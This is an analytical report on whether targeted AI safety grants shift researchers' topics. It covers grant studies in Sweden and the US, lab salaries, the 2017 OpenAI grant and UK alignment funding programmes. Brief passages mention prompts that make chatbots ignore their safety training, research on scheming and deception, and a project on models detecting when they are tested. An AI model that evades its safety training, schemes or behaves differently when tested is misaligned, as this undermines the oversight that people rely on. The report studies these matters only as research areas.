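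Mancuso and Broström checked several other explanations. Winners might hire students and postdocs, publish more papers on all topics and so dilute their average score. Winners published 0.88 more papers than rejected applicants, relative to their earlier output, but the difference was not significant. This check is rather weak, because its margin of error also allows for an increase of three or four papers. A delay between winning a grant and publishing the results could also hide an effect, but the movement of applicants relative to non-applicants flattened out from the third year, with no late rise.

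Young men who won tended to move away from the call's topic relative to rejected applicants. The result was only weakly significant and came from a model that tested a dozen characteristics at once, so it could easily be a fluke.

The study followed only the lead researcher on each application, though students often do most of the work that a grant pays for. The students' papers probably carry the professor's name for a while, but the study doesn't count work they do later in another laboratory. The results therefore concern the direction of professors' work and may understate how many researcher-years the grants added to a topic.

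### Does applying change researchers?

Mancuso and Broström think that applying for targeted funding can change what scientists research, even if they don't win it. To write a proposal, scientists have to read about the topic, plan a project and often find new collaborators. An applicant who loses may still want to do the research, and can look for money elsewhere or carry out a cheaper version. Mancuso and Broström call this an application effect, as opposed to the funding effect of having the grant.

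About 88% of the Swedish applications failed, and those applicants shifted their topics as much as the winners did. If applying caused the shift, the call itself had a much larger effect than the grants, because most of the scientists it redirected did not receive one. Mancuso and Broström compare targeted grants to prizes, which can also influence people who don't win. They suggest that funders might spend less effort on holding grantees to their original plans.

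Alternatively, the people who apply may already be moving towards the topic. A materials scientist newly interested in batteries will notice a call for battery research, while a colleague with the same publication record but no such interest will ignore it. Five years later, the first scientist will have published more on batteries than the second, but would have done so even without the call.

Matching on earlier papers can't fully rule this out, because papers appear a year or more after the work begins. Someone who changed direction six months before the call would look the same as someone who hadn't. The test for parallel trends has the same limitation, and the three-year averages obscure when a move began. In the working paper, Mancuso and Broström argue that targeted calls leave less room than open ones for proposals based on work already under way. They acknowledge, though, that applicants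 may have had unpublished work on the topic, and the published article does not claim to have separated the effect of applying from the selection of people who apply.

They also cite a study of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research. The applicants went on to publish more than comparable scientists who hadn't applied, whether or not they won funding. Applying may itself have led them to publish more, but it is equally possible that more ambitious scientists apply for grants.

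The value of a grant depends heavily on which explanation is right. If applying leads people to change topics, the call draws effort away from their earlier work, and the funder should count changes among rejected applicants as part of its effect. If people were moving anyway, much of the apparent shift would have happened without the call. Both explanations could also be partly right, for example if a call speeds up a move that a scientist had been considering for years.

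To distinguish between the explanations, a funder could personally invite a random selection of several thousand eligible scientists to apply, then track the papers of both the invited and the uninvited. If the invited group moved further towards the topic, the invitations would have caused the difference. To measure the effect of money, the funder could choose grant recipients at random from the applications that passed a quality threshold.

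#### Why winners may drift from their plans

Researchers who win a grant don't always stick to its topic. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that they commonly changed direction between funding and publication. Nearly all mentioned serendipity, and several said that failed experiments had led them somewhere useful. Several also described how institutions had moved malaria researchers onto COVID.

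Funders' attitudes also made a difference. One interviewee compared some funders to trains, which can only go to a set destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Many of those who had changed direction said their funding gave them a protected space to do it. Collaborators were another common influence, which gives some support to the idea that finding partners for a proposal can change what people work on.

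Twenty-one interviews can't show how often any of this happens, but they help explain the Swedish result. A winner with a flexible grant can use the security to try something new, while a rejected applicant may stay with the proposal because it is the best plan available and another funder might pay for it. Mancuso and Broström similarly suggest that contracts and evaluation forms probably did little to keep winners on the call's topic.

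Career stage may influence topic choice more than any one grant does. *Off the beaten path*, a study of academics' moves into new fields, found that each step up the academic ladder made such a move more likely. It found no relation between funding and whether academics moved. Among those who did, people with a grant tended to go further from their earlier work, although this result is tentative.

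### Why the results differ

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of targeted money in the United States. It examined clean-energy grants from the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine. After scientists received a grant, their research became more similar to the grant's topic than the research of matched controls did. The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an agency within the Department of Energy that explicitly tries to bring new scientists into clean energy. General calls for proposals from the National Science Foundation had a smaller effect.

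This is the best evidence in any of the studies that a funder can draw in outsiders if it tries. It is weaker evidence that the money caused researchers to change topics, because people who apply to ARPA-E are presumably already interested in energy, and matched controls may not be. The Swedish study found a similar gap between applicants and non-applicants, even when the applicants received no funding.

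The research also doesn't show which fields lost researchers' effort. The Sloan Foundation, which paid for Popp and Acuna's work, wanted to know whether established researchers who took up a new priority moved away from their old subjects. A rise in similarity to the grant's topic can't show this, because it could come from a chemist who gave up work on drugs or from one who gave up work on a different kind of fuel.

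Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from whom they compared and what they measured.

| Study | Groups compared | Change measured |
|---|---|---|
| Myers | Winners and rejected applicants | Towards the call |
| Madsen and Nielsen | Thematic and open grants | Away from earlier work, in papers from the grant |
| RoRI | Targeted and open grants | Change in topics across a researcher's papers |
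| Mancuso and Broström | Winners, rejected applicants and non-applicants | Towards the call, across a researcher's papers |
| Popp and colleagues | Funded scientists and matched controls | Towards the grant's topic |

Most of these results are compatible. A scientist might become interested in a topic, apply to a call on it and win, then write several papers on it under the grant while continuing older projects. The grant papers would differ from the scientist's earlier work, as in Britain, but the full list of publications would change only gradually, as in Norway and Switzerland. The scientist would also move closer to the topic than a colleague who never applied, as in the American energy study, but no closer than a rejected applicant with the same interest, as in Sweden.

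Myers's results on winners are harder to reconcile with the Swedish ones. According to Mancuso and Broström's summary, NIH winners moved towards the call more than rejected applicants did, but the difference faded after about five years. They suggest that the funder, the field or the measure could explain the contrast. The NIH study used a standard vocabulary of medical terms, which suits medicine better than the mixture of subjects in the Swedish calls. Biomedical researchers may also depend more on a particular grant. A project that needs new animals and equipment is hard to start after a rejection, whereas a Swedish computer scientist might only need time.

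The design of the calls probably also matters. One of the two British councils considered fit with a strategic priority as one factor in assessing proposals, which gave applicants an incentive to present existing work in new terms. The Swedish foundation sent its reviewers the applicants' CVs, and reviewers who look at past work will tend to favour people who have already done something similar. ARPA-E, by contrast, set out to find newcomers. RoRI likewise found that funders call programmes with very different aims and rules "targeted", and it expects their effects to differ.

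### What carries over to alignment

Alignment funders are small next to most of these agencies. The two British councils together invest £1.3 billion a year, and ARPA-E's budget has ranged from about $200 million to $450 million, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. But Open Philanthropy expected to make more than $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025, over twice what the Swedish foundation spends each year across all its fields, so size alone is not a reason to dismiss the Swedish results.

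The number of other funders may matter more. Mancuso and Broström expect that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere, which would narrow the gap between them and the winners. Scientists in Sweden could apply to other grant programmes, and many had university posts. An independent alignment researcher who lives on a grant may have to give up the work after a rejection, so funding probably affects topic more for such researchers than it did in Sweden. It may have less effect than in Sweden on a well-known safety group that several funders already support.

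Because industry pay is high, a rejected applicant to a safety call may take a job at an AI company and publish little or nothing, a problem the academic studies hardly had to consider. If the grant would have kept that person in safety research, it would have made a large difference, but a comparison of published topics would miss it because people without papers have no similarity score. Myers's fourfold figure concerns money for research, which buys equipment and staff, so it can't be converted into the salary that would persuade someone to turn down a company.

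Machine-learning researchers should find it easy to move into alignment because they already have most of the skills. By Myers's reasoning, a modest grant might be enough to persuade them. A biologist or a philosopher has more to learn and also faces the pivot penalty, the fall in a paper's impact as its authors move further from their earlier work.

The easier it is for a researcher to move into alignment, though, the harder the move is to detect from text. Two papers on training models with human feedback may use nearly the same words even if one team wants safer models and the other wants a better product. A map with 868 topics for all of science would probably assign both papers to the same topic. Measuring topic similarity might therefore detect a physicist's move into alignment fairly well but miss many moves from capabilities research, which may be the most valuable ones. Anyone who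 repeated these studies for alignment would need people to read the papers and judge their purpose.

The application effect, if it is real, may also be weaker in alignment, because it depends on the work that goes into a proposal and both OpenAI and Open Philanthropy made it easy to apply. Easy forms attract more applicants, but writing a 300-word expression of interest is unlikely to lead anyone to a new research programme or new collaborators. Open Philanthropy's applicants who went on to write full proposals would be more comparable to the Swedish applicants.

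Alignment funders have most of the information needed for a study like the Swedish one because they know whom they rejected. Evaluators could similarly compare participants in training programmes with applicants who narrowly missed a place. In Sweden, most of the shift in researchers' topics had happened by the third year after a call. Researchers applied for OpenAI's grants around the turn of 2024, so their publications should by now show most of any similar shift, but checking this would require OpenAI to share the applicants' names.

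## Researchers who came from AI capabilities work

Evidence on researchers who moved from capabilities work into safety comes mostly from pay figures, individual careers and grantmakers' impressions, because comparing the text of published papers would miss many of these moves. A grant means something different to staff of frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced AI models), to academic machine-learning researchers, and to people who would otherwise have joined a lab.

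### Staff of frontier labs

Labs pay far more than grants do. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts Anthropic's average spending per employee at $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026. That rate is about $1.28 million a year. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports from company accounts that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff that year.

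OpenAI's current safety fellowship pays $3,850 a week, according to Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. That would be about $200,000 over a year, less than a sixth of Anthropic's average. Grants from the British government's Alignment Project range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*. UK AISI has announced 60 awards. Even if they used the project's whole £27 million, they would average £450,000, enough to cover one employee at OpenAI's British arm for about ten weeks.

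These averages overstate what a grant would have to match, because they include staff who aren't researchers and much of the cost is shares, whose value can change quickly. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a digest of a Guardian report, splits the British total into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares, so salaries alone averaged about £790,000. The average including shares was £1.1 million a year earlier.

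High pay can also make it easier to leave capabilities work. Someone who has sold enough lab shares can live on a small stipend or without one. But if they would have used their savings to do safety research anyway, a grant doesn't change whether they do it.

Some grant-funded employers try to narrow the pay gap with frontier labs. NeuronFeed reports that Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, pays more than nonprofits and universities usually do but less than frontier labs, which offer equity packages.

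Besides money, skepticism about the risk is an obstacle. Fortune (August 2024) noted that many leading AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the safety community exaggerated AI's threat to humanity. A capabilities researcher who agrees with them has little reason to take a pay cut to work on safety.

The best-known people to leave labs for nonprofits were already working on safety or policy. Miles Brundage led an OpenAI team that studied how the company and society should prepare for AGI. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he was leaving to found or join a policy nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that nearly half of the staff who once focused on long-term risks had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2025). If some of them later took grants, the grants went to people who had been doing safety research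 inside a company, or who had already decided to leave it.

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's cofounder and chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind on everything from early alignment theory to experiments on production models, according to 80,000 Hours. But Irving's last job before Resolution was chief scientist of UK AISI, so Resolution most likely came out of government safety research.

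Paul Christiano's career is harder to classify, because his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI could count as either safety or capabilities research. He founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, then evaluated frontier models for the US government, and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. John Schulman, who led alignment work on products such as ChatGPT, left OpenAI for a rival lab, according to Futurism, and the move did not involve a grant.

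None of these is a clear case of someone leaving a capabilities team because of a grant. But journalists mostly cover prominent people, and an engineer who left a model-training team for a nonprofit would probably not make the news.

### Academic machine-learning researchers

Professors can keep their salary when they take a safety grant, so they weigh it against other grants rather than against shares in an AI lab. They should therefore be much easier to attract than lab staff, but it is often unclear whether they are leaving capabilities research at all.

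A professor might have shown in 2019 that tiny changes to a photograph could fool an image classifier, and in 2024 that strange prompts could make a chatbot ignore its safety training, using many of the same methods to study much the same question. The first paper could count as capabilities research, because a classifier that is hard to fool is a better product. It could also count as safety research, or as neither. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, would probably class the first paper as reliability research and the second as safety research, because Silva's definition of safety covers only highly capable systems. A count based on these classes would record the professor as having moved into safety, even though the main change was the type of model being attacked.

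Silva used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. The first stage picked out possible safety and ethics papers, and the second removed those in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The total number of accepted papers nearly tripled over the same period, but that growth alone would have raised the number of safety papers to only about 100.

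The boundary of safety research is uncertain. When Silva ran a second language model on a sample, the two models agreed well on which papers might concern safety or ethics. They agreed less on whether the concern was central to a paper (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 of these disagreements. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keyword lists followed by a language-model filter. It counted 2,874 papers with only safety keywords and another 609 with both safety and ethics keywords, compared with Silva's six-year total of 2,182 safety papers. Part of the difference may come from which papers each study examined, but a broader definition of safety will make more researchers look like either newcomers to the field or veterans of it.

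Neither count includes data on who paid for the research. The timing suggests the recent large funding calls did not start the growth. Silva's count of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, when OpenAI's Fast Grants were new and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had not yet opened. Earlier grants must have paid for some of the papers. But ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had given thousands of researchers a new kind of system to study, whether or not a safety funder supported them.

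The topics fit this explanation. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) made up 72% of the safety papers. Companies that sell chatbots have their own reasons to want all three. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risks. A grant for interpretability is therefore more likely than a grant for research on scheming to reach a professor who would have taken up the subject anyway.

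Ethics papers kept a roughly steady share of the total, so safety's extra share came from the rest of machine learning, either because established researchers changed topic or because new ones arrived. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of active authors explained nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers. For submissions to ICLR, one of Silva's ten conferences, the increase in authors accounted for 101.4% of the growth, which means that output per author fell slightly. If safety followed the same pattern, many of its authors were students with no earlier research to leave. But the study didn't look at safety papers separately, and the professors who supervise those students must also have changed direction to some extent.

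### People who would have joined a lab next

Someone choosing a first or second job can take a grant without giving up an existing lab salary. In an online discussion in 2023, a prospective donor said they would have given the Long-Term Future Fund $300,000 to $400,000 if they hadn't worried that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities. One of the fund's managers replied that the fund's shortage of money was probably sending more researchers to Anthropic, because there were so few other safety jobs. The manager knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a job near safety with some security. A good fraction of the people the manager wanted to fund but couldn't seemed significantly less likely to join a lab if they got the money.

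The manager's guess was informed, because the manager had recently evaluated more of the fund's AI safety applications than anyone else there. But the manager was replying to a potential donor and gave no numbers. The only named example was the manager, who had turned down an offer from Anthropic the previous December and worked at a nonprofit that tested AI models.

The claim applied to a fund that was short of money. If donations had allowed the fund to return to its lower standard of early 2023, the manager would have made more grants for promising people to build skills. The manager expected those grants to help capabilities more than grants to people whom Anthropic would already hire but who chose not to work there. Safety funding has grown a great deal since 2023, and hiring at the labs has also grown, so the guess may now be wrong in either direction.

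A second manager acknowledged that some grantees go on to work at companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind. This manager thought safety work there was good for the world but opposed taking other roles at the big labs. A reader concerned about the interviews for capabilities teams asked whether better career advice would help. If it would, advice might achieve some of what a grant does for less money.

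For people in this position, a grant changes how likely they are to take a capabilities job. To use invented numbers, if a grant lowered someone's chance of spending the next year on a capabilities team from 40% to 10%, ten such grants would reduce capabilities work by three researcher-years on average. If a grantee joins a capabilities team a year later, the grant has only delayed the move, and the lab may get a better-trained researcher.

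The best evidence on those odds would be what rejected applicants do next. Someone on another forum asked whether anybody had studied people who fall just below the funding bar, and whether those people ended up in capabilities work. The replies were based on people the respondents knew. One respondent said that many such people they knew were software engineers or living on short grants while they built up their skills, and that a couple had started master's degrees or doctorates. The respondent expected that more of them would do machine-learning engineering if there were more such jobs.

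This seems rather different from the fund manager's account, but the two may describe different people. Anthropic is more likely to hire the strongest applicants, whom the manager most wanted to fund, than those who narrowly missed a grant. The respondent also left out everyone who had stopped engaging with AI safety, and the people who took capabilities jobs could be in that group.

### When safety money leads people into capabilities

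The same discussion about the Long-Term Future Fund also covered how much the safety community had sped up AI. The manager who had turned down Anthropic thought the overwhelming majority of the community's contributions came from people directly trying to make AI more capable. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was not a side effect of alignment research. The main exception, in the manager's view, was applied work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second manager gave more weight to introductions and ideas. Concern about safety helped lead Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to found DeepMind, and the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, their first funder.

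If they are right, a funder worried about advancing AI capabilities should look at where its grantees later work as well as what they publish. For example, some alumni of funded training programmes now work at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

#### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The most disputed case is a three-year, $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, although Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other member.

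Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Christiano and Dario Amodei, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

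Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money from Open Philanthropy's grant didn't matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else from it, most obviously an endorsement as a safety venture. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

People disagreed about how much Open Philanthropy's money mattered to OpenAI. A later critic pointed out that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses. That puts its total expenses at about $32 million, and the grant of $10 million a year was equal to nearly a third of them. Defenders replied that OpenAI already existed and didn't need the grant to survive. According to one account, Sam Altman, later its chief executive, had offered the board seat as a friendly invitation rather than to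 close a deal. Others answered that the grant should be judged against what OpenAI would have done with less money or worse terms from investors. If another donor would have given the same amount, the grant gave Open Philanthropy a board seat without adding to capabilities research.

One defender thought the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, because the board seat had made it easier to influence OpenAI. The defender estimated that OpenAI employees with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years, and thought the $30 million had a tiny effect by comparison. The grant may have encouraged some of these employees to join by implicitly endorsing OpenAI, but the defender did not think it was why most of them joined. The defender guessed that having them at OpenAI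 was good overall because of their influence and safety work, though not because of their capabilities work.

A critic replied that if the employees had sped up AI that much, the grant looked even worse. The disagreement depends heavily on how many of them came because of the grant. If it was responsible for 5% of their effect, an invented figure, it brought advanced AI forward by 9 to 55 days. With the 600 safety researchers assumed earlier, safety research would lose 15 to 90 researcher-years. At $400,000 per researcher-year, $30 million would have paid for 75. On these assumptions, the harm from recruitment could be trivial or could exceed the benefit of any direct safety research the money might have bought, before counting any benefit from the board seat.

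That benefit is just as hard to estimate. The defender credited the board seat with increasing OpenAI's emphasis on alignment, and another commenter pointed to the company's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to the problem. A sceptic replied that 20% of OpenAI's computing power in 2023 would be a tiny fraction of its total in 2027. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and failed to keep him out, critics called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. One reply was that prediction markets had given Altman a substantial chance of staying out, so the seat wasn't obviously worthless beforehand.

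Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, but that it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He ranked the grant among neither Open Philanthropy's best nor its worst.

### How large this source could be

Pay limits how many people grants can attract from AI labs. Even the $140 million that Open Philanthropy expected to grant in 2025 would cover only about 110 people for a year at Anthropic's average cost per person, with nothing left for experiments. Researchers do accept lower pay for work they believe in, but few such moves are documented, and most involve people who already worked on safety.

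People on their way to a lab are probably a larger group. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of a funder's 100 grantees could have joined a capabilities team, and that the grant lowered their chance of doing so by 30 percentage points on average. Then 9 of the 100 researcher-years would come from capabilities research. For 25 to come from there, the grant would have to lower that chance by 83 points, which would mean that nearly all 30 were about to take such jobs. The fund manager's comments are consistent with 9, but both they and the accounts of rejected applicants are anecdotal, so 2 or 15 would be hard to rule out.

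How academics are classified could completely change the total, because they made up nearly all the named recipients of Open Philanthropy's earlier alignment call. Capabilities work may be the largest source of all if it includes their previous machine-learning research. But if most of that research does little to speed up dangerous AI, their years count much like those of researchers from another field.

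## Researchers who came from other fields

In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project with just over £15 million and invited applications from people who had never thought about alignment. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the applications. Meanwhile, new partners, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, raised the fund to £27 million. The 60 funded projects are in only eight countries, compared with 42 for the applications, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

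UK AISI describes the projects as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. This doesn't show how many of the researchers came from those fields, because a computer scientist can lead a project that uses economics. Also, learning theory, the mathematical study of what machines can learn from data, is already part of machine learning.

### What UK AISI asked of newcomers

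UK AISI sorted its research questions by academic discipline, whereas Open Philanthropy had organised its 2025 call around research areas, most of them kinds of experiment on language models. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has a part on information theory, for example, and *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) covers questions for economists. UK AISI advised readers in *Our priority research areas* to skip to their own subject, so a game theorist could find a suitable problem without first studying the rest of the field. In their introduction to The Alignment Project, UK AISI staff wrote that they had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". They also encouraged anyone who saw a connection between their own research and alignment to send a proposal.

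UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also said that alignment needed expertise from researchers in many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". But one of the five selection criteria was whether the team had the expertise, experience and track record to do the work, and UK AISI asked for the applicants' five most relevant research outputs in the first form.

In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI said it would judge career changers without much research experience case by case, but was less likely to approve applicants who couldn't show that they had delivered work "in the field". "The field" probably meant whatever field the proposal drew on, since requiring past work in alignment would contradict the invitation to newcomers. On that reading, an accomplished economist with no alignment papers had a good chance, but a beginner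 in both subjects did not.

The terms of the grants also suited people who could use skills they already had more than those who first needed to learn machine learning. Applicants had six weeks from the launch to apply. UK AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months and would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills. It would pay doctoral students and postdocs for their time on a project, but would not fund a whole four-year doctorate.

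Newcomers got help from people who knew the subject. Each shortlisted team spent four weeks revising its proposal with a research sponsor from UK AISI, and winners could keep consulting the institute's experts. UK AISI also recruited advisers from outside alignment, including Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University, and Shafi Goldwasser, a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley. If applying for a grant can change what people research, four weeks of work with a specialist should change it more than writing a 300-word expression of interest.

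UK AISI made little effort to find out what applicants would do without the money. Applicants had to explain why their organisation needed it, but none of the five criteria concerned whether the research would happen anyway. For its separate Challenge Fund, UK AISI asks in *Grants* for research that would not otherwise occur. The Alignment Project also let applicants combine its money with other grants. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, acknowledges both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Either grant alone might have been enough to fund some version of that paper.

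UK AISI originally expected to open a second round in summer 2026. It later closed applications and said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it still planned other academic grants. It seems to have made no second-round awards, so the record consists of the first 60 projects.

### Eleven awards by prior work

UK AISI publishes the names of its awardees but doesn't say how many had worked on AI before. Announcements by funders and employers give enough detail to sort eleven projects. UK AISI described three of them. Brooks (2026) covers four more in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, which is about the Canadian awards made through CIFAR, a research organisation that helps to fund the Alignment Project. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names the leaders of another two. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex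 Smolin!* (2026) names the leader of one, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German AI research centre, names the leader of the other.

The table sorts each project by what its leaders mostly worked on before the award, regardless of their department or the project's title. "Outside AI" means that most of this earlier work had nothing to do with building or studying AI systems. A project's classification is doubtful if some of its leaders came from AI and others from outside it, or if their earlier work could reasonably be classified either way.

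| Project leaders | Main earlier work | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economic theory | Outside AI |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Economic theory | Outside AI |
| Yonatan Kahn | Particle physics | Outside AI |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | String theory (Silverstein); neuroscience and neural networks (Ganguli) | Doubtful |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Doubtful |
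| Bei Jiang | Statistics | Doubtful |
| John Duchi, with Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Statistics, optimisation and machine learning | Doubtful |
| Ben Van Roy | Reinforcement learning | AI |
| Zhijing Jin | Language models | AI |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Security and safety of AI systems | AI |
| LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit | AI safety | AI |

Of the eleven projects, three came from other fields, four came from AI, and four are doubtful, so the total from other fields is between three and seven.

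Most of the researchers who are hard to classify work in statistics. Kong and Jiang are statisticians, but both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which Canada created for AI researchers. Duchi is a professor of statistics and electrical engineering who helped invent a widely used method for training neural networks. Someone who thinks of machine learning as a branch of statistics would count all three as AI researchers.

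Classifying researchers by department or project title would have given different results. Van Roy works in a department of management science and engineering but has spent much of his career on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Brooks describes the Canadian projects as drawing on game theory, statistics and physics, but the game theory comes from Jin, who was already an AI researcher.

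These eleven are not a random sample of the 60. UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the projects, which probably favours unusual backgrounds. The others are included because an employer or a funder wanted publicity. Anyone could look up all the awardees' earlier papers, but if the rest are like these, classifying about a third of them would still be a matter of judgement.

A count of projects can also differ a lot from a count of researcher-years. The ELLIS Institute's grant pays five people to work full time for two years on whether models can detect when someone is testing them. That is ten researcher-years in a group that already worked on AI. The Canadian awards are $165,000 each, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year with a possible second. Each might pay for two or three junior researchers, so matching the ELLIS grant would take several awards.

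### An economics project and a physics project

Bergemann, at Yale, and Morris, at MIT, clearly belong in this group because they are known for mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested people with private information still reach a good result. Information design is the study of what to reveal to those people and when.

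Their project applies both to AI. One part models how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time and the trade-offs this creates. The other studies what UK AISI calls memory design. A developer can build an AI system that forgets on purpose, which gives whoever writes the rules an option that economists haven't had with people. For example, a company can't make a negotiator it hired forget last week's meeting.

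It is harder to say what Bergemann and Morris would have done without the grant. Both hold permanent chairs, so they would almost certainly have stayed in economics, but Bergemann was already writing about AI. In early 2025, several months before the Alignment Project opened, he published *The Economics of Large Language Models* with Alessandro Bonatti and Smolin, the leader of the other economics project. The paper is about how a seller should price access to language models. Without the grants, some of the time spent on the two funded projects might therefore have gone to research on the AI business rather than on auctions or taxation.

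Silverstein and Ganguli, both at Stanford, show that an academic label can reveal little about a researcher's earlier work. Silverstein is a string theorist. Ganguli trained in theoretical physics, then moved to neuroscience and the theory of neural networks. In 2015 he co-invented diffusion models, the method behind many image generators. The paper that introduced them would count as capabilities research under most definitions.

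Ganguli had also received alignment funding before. Open Philanthropy listed him under interpretability among the recipients of its earlier alignment call, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates those awards to April 2022. Only Silverstein's involvement could make the physics project count as a move from another field.

The project concerns optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers may fit the training data equally well, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which treats training as the motion of an object that never loses energy. Physicists have formulas for how likely such an object is to be in each place, so in principle researchers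 could calculate which settings the optimiser will tend to find, and then try to steer training away from a simple, misaligned solution towards a more complex, aligned one.

The project will also test whether a change to the attention blocks, a central part of today's language models, makes training faster and improves performance. If so, any company could use the change to train more capable models for the same money. The method might still be worth having for safety, but v, the value of a year of safety research in the earlier formulas, would have to be lowered to account for this effect. Kahn's project raises a milder version of the same problem. It tests theories of how models learn and improve with scale, using simulated particle-physics data for which the researchers know exactly which process produced each example. Better theories of scaling would also help companies plan larger models.

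### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, gave mathematicians and logicians a much more specific task. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to use AI agents to model critical systems, such as the software and machinery of a power grid, and to prove that these systems meet safety requirements. The programme has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project.

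People first write a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and then a specification of what counts as safe. An AI system later produces a controller and a proof that the controller will meet the specification in that world model. A much simpler program checks the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI system that wrote it, but they still have to trust the world model.

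ARIA recruited a group of theorists to design a precise language for writing models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, their expertise includes proof theory and category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Sam Staton at Oxford works on a categorical treatment of probability. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham works on certificates that a random process will behave as required over time. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, takes part as an independent researcher. Most of the group's leaders have backgrounds in logic, formal verification or the theory of programming languages. Vanessa Kosoy is an exception, having worked for years on a mathematical theory of alignment.

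Judged by its researchers' prior work, Safeguarded AI drew far more heavily on other fields than did the eleven Alignment Project awards that were sorted. But the researchers from other fields worked on projects close to what they already knew. Two of the projects, *Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics* and *Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets*, have titles that could easily belong to ordinary grants in theoretical computer science.

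### Old tools on a new problem

The same is true of much of the Alignment Project. Jiang, for example, can contribute without becoming a different kind of researcher. Brooks describes Jiang's plan as using standard statistical tools for rare events, which few people apply to language models. If a model fails once in a million uses, someone who runs a thousand tests will see no failures 99.9% of the time. Insurers and engineers have similar problems with floods and bridge collapses, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate the risk of events that are missing from the data.

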